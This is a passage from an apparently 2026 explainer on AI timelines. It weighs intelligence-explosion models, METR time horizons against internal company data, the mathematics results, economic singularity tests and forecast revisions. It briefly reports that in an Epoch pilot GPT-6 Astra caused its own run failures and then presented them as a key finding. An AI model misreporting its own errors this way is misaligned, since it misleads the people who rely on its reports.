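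Whether Anthropic did this is not public. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data insight for Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That shows Anthropic had plenty of new computing power, but not how much of it went to experiments. Tadepalli's even split also assumes that Anthropic could expand its research compute without the cost rising steeply, which is doubtful because it also needs chips to serve its customers.

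It is still fair to credit AI when explaining the past year, because without it the extra chips would have had nothing useful to run. But that isn't a good reason to predict an explosion, because AI can multiply research labour in months, while nobody can multiply the world's supply of chips that quickly.

### When the loop can sustain itself

For this reason, most researchers ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. Better AI would then have to speed up research faster than new ideas become harder to find.

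The test depends on the returns to research, which is the number of times AI's research capacity doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of the total takes twice as much new research as the last, so progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1% more cumulative research makes AI technology 0.4% better, and that 1% better technology supplies 3% more research labour. The returns are 0.4 × 3, or 1.2, so the loop accelerates. If waiting for experiments to run wastes half of the extra labour's effect, the returns fall to 0.6 and the loop fades, even though AI is as good at research as before.

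Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that one ratio is not enough, because better AI helps AI research in two ways. Efficiency gains get more work out of each chip on tasks that AI can already do, which is like adding more automated researchers. Capability gains let AI do tasks that only people could do before. The loop accelerates only if the returns to both are above 1, and the lower of the two determines the pace.

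Suppose a lab has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of another 9,000. If AI becomes able to do every research task but no more efficient, the lab reaches the equivalent of 10,000 researchers and stays there, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. If AI becomes endlessly efficient but can do only half of the tasks, the other half limits the lab to the equivalent of about 5,900 researchers, using Tadepalli's value for how well tasks substitute for one another. The lab can keep growing only if AI both becomes more efficient and can do more of the tasks. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 366,000.

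He estimated the returns to capability by combining METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths, to show how quickly the share of tasks AI can't do is shrinking. For efficiency, he relied mostly on published estimates of how much less computing power the same task needs each year.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Returns to efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

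Both central estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency, 1.07, is only slightly above. At that value, each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate of AI technology by about 5%. At the bottom of the interval, each doubling would cut the growth rate by about a third, and at the top it would almost triple the rate. When Tadepalli drew random values for all the inputs, an explosion followed in 49% of cases.

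That 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of about ten. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. A rising time horizon, which people cite most often as a sign of the singularity, is mainly evidence about capability, which is probably not the constraint.

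The model leaves out two things that could slow AI progress. It counts only the computing power that runs automated researchers, so a shortage of computing power for experiments or training has no effect in it. Tadepalli says the model doesn't cover this. The model also lets each gain take effect immediately, with no generation time, which is why its explosions end in a finite-time singularity. Adding either limit would make a runaway less likely than his figure suggests.

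### Davidson's reading and Naam's

Davidson considers METR's assessment strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, because AI already helps more than he expected and is improving faster. He considers it moderate evidence for an explosion after that point.

Davidson changed his mind mostly about the first link in the loop. Anthropic's index rose by about two years' worth of progress, and research labour seems to have grown far more than he would have expected from that rise. If AI isn't responsible for the faster progress, something else must explain it. Research effort may now produce more improvement than before, which would strengthen the third link. Davidson allows one other explanation, that hiring or growth in experiment compute also sped up, which Tadepalli proposed ten days later.

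Davidson changed his mind least about the second link. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. He wrote in the first version of his essay, on 12 November, that this "rules out" strong bottleneck views, but six days later he said only that it counts against the most extreme one. The softer wording is right, because a doubling is also consistent with the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs. If so, progress at fixed compute would slow however many automated researchers there were.

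He is more cautious than the AI Futures Project, whose revised dates appear in *Turn a trend into a date*. But he also thinks automating AI research would make progress much faster, even if that progress didn't keep accelerating.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress. But he argues that, on the best current data, this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, his estimate is 0.1 to 0.2, well below the bottom of Tadepalli's interval for efficiency. His reasons are that real research is harder than benchmarks, that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing.

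Naam published this on 27 September, and one of his supporting points was that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment is evidence against that point, at least for one company and for well-specified tasks, but it does not refute his central argument. Anthropic's pace doubled during a year in which the company was also rapidly adding chips, so the doubling does not show what the loop could do on its own. A faster-rising benchmark index also does not refute the argument that benchmarks overstate research ability.

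By Davidson's reasoning, an explosion would become more likely if progress sped up to many times today's pace while research compute grew no faster than before. It would become less likely if AI kept multiplying research labour but the pace stopped rising. Naam's case would fail if a company kept up its pace on real research problems without its usual growth in chips and staff. Naam says that he could be wrong and that everyone needs better data.

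Some of this evidence may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs and how the company divides its computing power. Regular figures on that division would show whether research compute grew along with researcher uplift, as Tadepalli suspects. His 49% depends mostly on the rate of efficiency progress, which is harder to get. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, which bear directly on that rate, but they are among the evidence the company redacted.

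## Compare benchmark trends with real work

METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and Anthropic's models seem to be improving at about twice their earlier pace, but both findings concern well-specified tasks that a program can score. The journalist Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that benchmark tasks are mostly self-contained and easy to check. Much human work is neither, and the gains matter less to the singularity argument if they are limited to tasks with checkable answers.

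### METR's judgment tasks

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment and are relevant to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The designs are nevertheless improving. A year ago METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at evaluation design, and it now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design can be competent without being one a researcher would use. Two verbal grades a year apart are too little data to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

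In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By September, METR (2026) was testing Mythos 5.1 on a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report on it.

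### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Graders apply the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task.

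| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Average score on Epoch's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 65% (October) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 to 169 | 65% (October) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 65% (November) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | about 82% (November) |

The two newest models are level on the index but 17 points apart on real work. OpenAI's newer model scored at least five points higher on the index than its predecessor, but its work score did not change. OpenAI's two work scores come from different rounds of testing, which may differ in their details, but the 17-point gap comes from a single round.

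Models may be meeting the easier requirements first, so a score of 82% does not mean that AI is 82% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues give the example of a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Anyone who receives such a report has to find the mistake before using any of it. In November, Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a second copy of a model to check the first may not help much.

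Epoch drops tasks once AI can do them, so the result that no task met the standard is weaker evidence of AI's limits than it seems. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and now partly automates that step. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

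Epoch's scores can't be compared with METR's hours, but the figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI can. In the essay with the 26.7-hour estimate, Naam compares time horizons based on benchmarks with those the two companies found internally, all at an 80% success rate.

| Benchmark-based estimate | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
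|---|---|---|
| Same model, converted from the Epoch index | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Best model on 1 September, converted (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The bottom row implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The top row is the fairer comparison because it uses the same model on both sides.

Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports some results from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026). Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Success therefore depends heavily on the kind of task, which a single time horizon doesn't show.

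Google's data come from its safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The report's two main findings on AI research are that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" and that AI is automating some parts of the research while people remain involved.

Two months earlier, in September, OpenAI had sounded more confident. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a horizon of 12 minutes, because a system can complete some tasks that take people several days and still fail more than a fifth of those that take half an hour.

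### How comparable the measures are

Much of Naam's gap comes from using an 80% success threshold. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon is roughly two hours. METR's figure for the best public models is 27 hours, about 13 times as long. The comparison is rough because it spans different models and months, but the gap is far smaller than Naam's factor of 133.

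The benchmark side of the comparison also looks too high. Naam's conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September, while METR's measurement from November is a 50% horizon of 27 hours. 80% horizons have usually been a fifth to a tenth as long as 50% horizons, so METR's tasks would suggest an 80% horizon of about three to five hours. The ratios of 33 and 41 rely on the same kind of conversion, so they may be inflated too.

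Whose time is measured may also matter. METR records how long tasks take newcomers, who can need five to 18 times as long as insiders. If the companies' figures reflect how long their own staff would take, this difference alone could explain much of a 33-fold gap. Errors in METR's human times matter less, and correcting one of them would widen the gap. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28% to 47%.

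Even a true ratio of 33 would overstate the difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 12 minutes to 30 takes little extra ability.

The best reply to Naam, one of three objections he takes up in his essay, is that some real requests are impossible. An employee may ask for an analysis of data that don't exist, or for a fix to a problem that lies elsewhere. METR removes broken tasks from its collection, but an office can't remove impossible requests this way. The made-up model from *Find out what is doubling* has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1. If 15% of its requests are impossible, it must succeed at 94% of the others (0.80 ÷ 0.85) to reach 80% overall.

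| Share of requests that are impossible | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 96 minutes |
| 15% | 7.5 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 20% | none | 72 minutes |

When 15% of requests are impossible, the same model's 80% horizon falls by three quarters and its 50% horizon by less than a third. For a model whose curve is as shallow as Claude Opus 4.6's, the 80% horizon would fall about tenfold. Combined with the difference between insiders and outsiders, this could eliminate the whole factor of 33.

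A defender of Naam might answer that this goes a little too far, because a good employee should notice when a request makes no sense. Impossible requests also can't explain his other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it should have more than doubled in those four months. A fixed share of impossible requests shortens every horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't change the growth rate.

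Staff might be handing over harder work whenever the models improve, which could keep measured success level while ability rises. OpenAI's September report describes agents handling increasingly complex tasks. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. A company could do the same by saving a set of real requests and rerunning them with each new model.

The growth rate matters more than the size of the gap. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmarks by a year and a half at the current pace. If the internal horizon doubles more slowly than the benchmark horizon, the delay grows each year, and so does the error in the dates people project from METR's chart.

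### The results in mathematics

Recent progress in mathematics is evidence against concluding from all this that AI is weak. In the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. That pace is 16 times that of the previous best year, when four were resolved.

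In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each on three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. According to the hypothesis, the work needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. The refutation is an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly, and Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, notes that it came with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in late November.

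Test scores rose just as fast. When Epoch launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, in July 2025, the best score on that tier was about 5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98%.

These results also weaken the argument that AI scores poorly on real work because it can only recombine what people already know. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. So AI does not succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, which some people consider the easier kind of result.

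### How both can be true

Thousands of failed attempts at a proof are acceptable if a mathematician can recognise the one that succeeds. Suppose an AI has one chance in 1,000 of proving a theorem on each attempt. Then 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance (1 − 0.999^3,000) of producing at least one correct proof. Real attempts are less independent, so repeating them helps less than this. A proof checker can pick out a correct proof. Without one, the user would have to find about three correct proofs among 3,000 attempts.

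Checkable answers also help during training, which may be why the speed-up Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics. The same study found no speed-up in a measure based on WeirdML, a test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their training on such conditions. However, the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the study could have missed a small change.

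People also count the two kinds of result differently. The mathematics record lists successes, and an unsolved problem leaves nobody worse off, but an employer has to deal with every failure. Resolving 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems was a historic achievement, but when an AI meets 82% of the requirements for a report at Epoch, somebody has to redo part of it.

The singularity argument therefore depends heavily on how much of AI research a program can check, as it can check a proof. A program can measure whether a change makes code faster or a new training method lowers a model's error, although a large training run takes far more computing than checking a proof. Other parts of the research, such as choosing which experiments to run on the available chips, are more like METR's evaluation designs. OpenAI's September report says that people still set its research priorities and judge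 which ideas and results to pursue. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether automated tests that need little computing can replace much of that judgment. If they can, the mathematics results are a good guide to what comes next in AI research.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to look for a singularity in economic statistics. He defines a singularity as a sharp acceleration in economic growth as computing improves, and uses growth of 20% a year as a working threshold.

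Growth in his model depends on how easily computing can replace other things. If computing makes up 5% of an economy and grows by 50% a year while the rest grows by 2%, the whole economy grows by 4.4%. If firms and consumers can readily substitute computing for labour and other goods, they spend a larger share of their money on it as it gets cheaper. Once computing makes up half the economy, growth reaches 26%. If substitution is difficult, computing's share shrinks as its price falls. When that share is 1%, the economy grows by about 2.5%, and its slower parts limit growth however good computers become.

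Nordhaus looked for economic signs that a singularity was approaching, including faster growth in productivity and wages, a rising share of spending on information goods, a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, and a rising share of computers and software in that capital. Most of his tests were negative. The two capital-related shares were rising, but at the rates he observed they would take around a century to reach the level of a singularity. His data ended before today's AI systems existed.

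| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Latest US figures |
|---|---|---|
| Growth heading for 20% a year | Not near | 4.3%, annual rate for the third quarter of 2026 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | 2.1% over the year to the third quarter |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | Yes, but slowly | Pay and benefits down to 49.6% of national income |

The growth figure, which Axios reported in November, is high for the United States. But an economy growing at 4.3% a year takes more than 16 years to double, compared with less than four years at 20%. Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better test. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the latest productivity growth is at the low end of its range over the past two years. At 2.1% a year, productivity doubles in 33 years.

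Only the trend in the third row resembles a singularity. The International Business Times reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of gross domestic income. The rest includes taxes and the earnings of the self-employed as well as income from capital. In Nordhaus's model, a singularity also makes wages and productivity grow faster, so a falling labour share with ordinary productivity growth matches only part of the pattern.

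### Whether the economy would lag behind

Economic data could look ordinary even if AI were improving explosively. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to measured output, and neither would a model that a company keeps to itself. Hong and colleagues also suggest that while AI falls short of the standard for a task, somebody still has to check and repair its work, so a rise from 65% to 82% may save little time. Once AI meets the standard, the employer can hand the task over to it. Steady progress in AI could therefore have little economic effect for years and a large one soon afterwards.

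The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factory productivity didn't surge until the 1920s, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric one, and much more once owners had rebuilt them around many small motors. AI reaches an office over the internet, so the delay should be shorter, but companies still have to reorganise their work around it.

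Some of the economic effect comes early, however. Business investment driven by the AI build-out helped raise third-quarter growth, and a data centre counts towards output when a company builds it, whether or not its models turn out to be useful. Fast growth during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence of a singularity, and slow productivity growth is also weak evidence against a future one.

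Nordhaus's tests are more useful for checking the claim that the singularity has already happened than the claim that it is near. If Altman meant an economic singularity when he said in July that we are "in the singularity", the productivity figures contradict him. But the figures can't rule out a singularity that begins next year. If AI took even a tenth as long as electricity to affect productivity, they might not show it until about four years after it began.

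## Turn a trend into a date

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster has to choose a starting value, a threshold, a doubling time and a success rate. The owner of the lily-pad lake had the first three. AI needs the fourth as well, because a model's 50% and 80% horizons are far apart. The rest is one line of arithmetic:

**time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ starting value)**

The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target horizon to the current one. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. A working month of 167 hours is about six times as long, or 2.6 doublings, which would take about nine months at 3.6 months per doubling. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long, or 6.2 doublings.

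| Threshold | Doublings from 27 hours | If each takes 1 month | If each takes 3.6 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 3 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 6 months | 22 months | 43 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 10 months | 34 months | 67 months |
| Forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | 12 months | 42 months | 81 months |

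At METR's current rate, models would reach a time horizon of one working year in autumn 2028. They would reach it in May 2027 if the doubling time were one month, and in summer 2030 if it were seven months, as in the old trend.

The date depends more on the doubling time than on the threshold. Making the threshold ten times longer adds 3.3 doublings, which take only one year at the current pace, while changing the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally.

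### Change one choice at a time

The next table starts from the 22-month figure for a working year and changes one choice per row, except in the last row, which changes two.

| Change | Time until a working-year horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 22 months |
| Starting value 2.3 times higher or lower | 18 or 27 months |
| Doubling time of 89 or 196 days | 18 or 40 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 17 months |
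| 80% success instead of 50% | 31 to 34 months |
| 80% success, starting from OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes | 48 months |

The factor of 2.3 comes from ErnestScribbler, who found that a plausible error in the human times could move the horizons by that much. The doubling times of 89 and 196 days are METR's January estimates, from trend lines that start in 2024 and 2019.

Requiring 80% success means starting from a horizon of about three to five hours, instead of 27 hours at 50%. That adds 2.3 to 3.3 doublings, or eight to 12 months, if the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons stays the same. Even with the smaller gap between those horizons, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about eight minutes today, which adds 28 months to the original 22. That figure is unreliable because the formula fits poorly at the extremes, but it shows that a user who needs 99% success would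 wait much longer than a 50% forecast implies.

The last row applies the same 3.6-month doubling time to the internal figure that Naam compares with METR's chart. Naam's data suggest that the internal horizon grows more slowly, so four years may be too short.

Combining the choices widens the range further. A higher starting value and an 89-day doubling time put the working year 15 months away, while OpenAI's internal horizon and a 196-day doubling time put it about seven years away.

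### Nobody knows which horizon equals human-level AI

A working month and a working year are convenient units of human time, but neither marks a known stage in AI development. Forecasters who need a meaningful threshold have had to guess one.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has tried to date the arrival of what it calls an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought this would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, this change moved his forecast about six months earlier. Two forecasters who worked on the group's original model had a much larger disagreement about a similar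 milestone. One required an 80% horizon of six weeks and the other ten years, a difference of more than six doublings.

By August the group had largely moved away from this method. It wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would.

The right threshold could be much shorter than a working year. Cotra argues that most software projects lasting many months can be split into pieces of a few weeks. If so, AI agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might complete projects of almost any size, with some agents planning and others doing the work. She doubts this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months.

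It could also be further away. A critic of the AI Futures Project who writes as titotal argues that an amateur can finish a week-long job by following tutorials, while a year-long job takes years of experience. AI also has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

An essay written after METR's January update included a guess that AI would need a time horizon of about six months to double the pace of a company's research. That guess has already proved too high. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, when the best public models had a horizon of 27 hours. Anthropic's internal models were stronger than its public ones, but probably not by the five doublings needed to reach six months.

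Even if a threshold for coding were correct, it would not apply to human-level AI, which also has to do work that no program can score. A singularity is even further away because it also needs something like Good's loop of redesign, and reaching a given number of hours on METR's chart, however high, would not show that this loop will start.

### How the AI Futures Project's model goes further

The group's original forecast, from April 2025, first counted the doublings needed to get from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes to a "superhuman coder". This AI could do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The doubling time started at about 4.5 months. The forecast then assumed that AI would speed up AI research along the way. In 45% of cases, the horizon also grew super-exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

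In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of this model. The super-exponential curve reaches infinity after 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1, by the formula in *Test whether the growth leads to a singularity*), whatever the starting horizon. The model would still predict superhuman coders before the end of 2029 even if the starting horizon were a nanosecond and the threshold were a trillion years.

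The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. That answers the nanosecond example but doesn't show that 10% is right, and the date depends heavily on that figure. In a later model, their central estimate was 8%. That change alone would move the point where the horizon becomes infinite from 45 months to 56.

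The forecasters also argued more generally for super-exponential growth. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. But METR scores AI against a fixed success rate, so an AI could beat people at every length and still have a finite horizon. The forecasters had acknowledged this problem in their original forecast. One of them, Eli Lifland, expects the super-exponential effect to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. Public models should enter that range in 2027, so we may soon be able to test this on METR's chart.

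The critique also exposed a bug. When titotal ran the model backwards, the results implied that AI had slowed research down in 2022. Fixing the error moved the forecasters' central date back by about nine months. After corrections from titotal, another critic and the forecasters themselves, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his estimated chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters still defended the model as better than intuition alone, but agreed with titotal that very different curves can fit the same data.

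The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the original had. Its August 2026 successor relied mainly on a different quantity, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The group assumed that this factor minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that the factor is 2 today, that the factor minus one doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder arrives when the factor reaches 20. The factor minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

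This threshold is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but the starting value is harder to measure. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for today's factor was 1.04. With that starting value, the same calculation puts the threshold nearly four years away.

### The revision of November 2026

Three months later, the group moved its dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), every author forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company would choose such an AI alone over the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

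The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Under even the most aggressive settings in August, their model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
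| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the levels of automation in Anthropic's research | Late 2027 |
| Extend what staff report about their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

These results are less independent than they look, because they draw heavily on evidence from one company. The full model's date is the weakest. It comes from keeping only the runs that matched an outcome to which the model had given a very low probability. That assumes these extreme runs were right, but the model may instead be wrong. A search for reasons why it had failed led to no strong conclusions. The date moved later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

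The simple methods deserve more weight, and most of them point to 2027. But they also assume that we can measure research taste and automation well enough to extrapolate them, and METR's results on judgment tasks give some reason to doubt that.

The speed of the revision is a reason for caution. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the authors, gave a 40% chance that even the Automated Coder would not arrive by January 2030. Less than three months later, he and his co-authors expected a more advanced milestone in 2027. A large change can be the right response to surprising evidence, but another surprise could move the dates just as far.

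### What other forecasters expect

*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. *Look for AI speeding up AI research* left open whether that acceleration will compound.

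Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). He would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting when they expect superintelligence in 2027. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Others expect slower progress. FutureSearch (2025), which helped produce the forecast for *AI 2027*, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Its October 2025 account quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who also expected a longer wait, on the main bottleneck: "Actually making it work." Both views predate the rapid progress of 2026. Naam's objection is newer and harder to dismiss, because he argues that forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's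 rely on benchmark trends that real research has not matched.

Mowshowitz warns that people use "timelines" for very different events, from AI taking over AI research to humanity losing control of its future. Sentinel's 2028 and Patel's 2030 therefore don't necessarily conflict, and neither is a date for Kurzweil's singularity or for his 2029 Turing test (see *Compare 2029 and 2045 with current trends*).

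### How earlier extrapolations fared

Forecasts of METR's time horizon are easier to score than forecasts of superintelligence. They have missed in both directions.

Early in 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought that 50% horizons might reach eight hours by that August. GPT-5, released that month, had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. A graph published with *AI 2027* projected an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) doubted this after seeing that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. The best model that December had an 80% horizon of 66 minutes.

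METR staff answered an informal poll about how long the best measured horizon would be at the end of 2026, when the best so far was 2 hours 42 minutes. On average, they gave a 68% chance of it passing 16 hours and a 29% chance of it passing 32 hours, which implies a median of a little over 20 hours. Only 10 to 12 people answered each question. One reader objected that 20 hours would be "way above-trend".

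Cotra forecast 24 hours in January, with a range of 15 to 40. In March, after METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecast was much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

| Forecast | Made for | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ryan_greenblatt's fast case | August 2025 | 8 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.8 doublings too high |
| *AI 2027* graph, 80% success | End of 2025 | 4 hours | 66 minutes | 1.9 doublings too high |
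| METR staff poll | End of 2026 | Just over 20 hours | 27 hours in November | About 0.4 doublings too low |
| Cotra, January | End of 2026 | 24 hours | 27 hours in November | 0.2 doublings too low |
| Cotra, March | End of 2026 | Over 100 hours | 27 hours in November | At least 1.9 doublings too high |

The last three could still change. At the current rate, the horizon would be about 35 hours at the end of December, above the poll's upper mark. METR's newer tasks are also harder, so the old ones might have given a higher figure, closer to Cotra's correction. Even so, her first forecast has been more accurate so far than her correction, which relied on a model whose horizon METR could only estimate as between five and 66 hours.

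The larger misses in the table are all just under two doublings, or about seven months at today's pace, and they come from forecasts made no more than about a year ahead. A working-year horizon is more than six doublings away, so there is more time for the trend to change.

Most other forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores the forecasts of a panel that Todd joined in August 2025. Most panelists expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Todd's own forecast of six hours still looks on track. He had predicted a best score on FrontierMath of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize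 problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

Todd found that AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

He attributes many of his errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, which often led him to forecast roughly halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The essay that followed METR's January update similarly predicted that doubling times would begin to lengthen in 2026 and return to seven months in 2027. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is evidence against the predicted slowdown in 2026, but not conclusively, because going from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025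 to 27 hours in a year is one doubling every five months. The change of tasks could account for the difference. If doubling times do return to seven months next year, the date for a working-year horizon moves from 2028 to around 2030.

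## Write down what Kurzweil predicted, and why

Kurzweil also got his dates by extending a trend, but his trend was in the price of computing, and he chose both dates long before today's AI models existed.

### The forecasts in order

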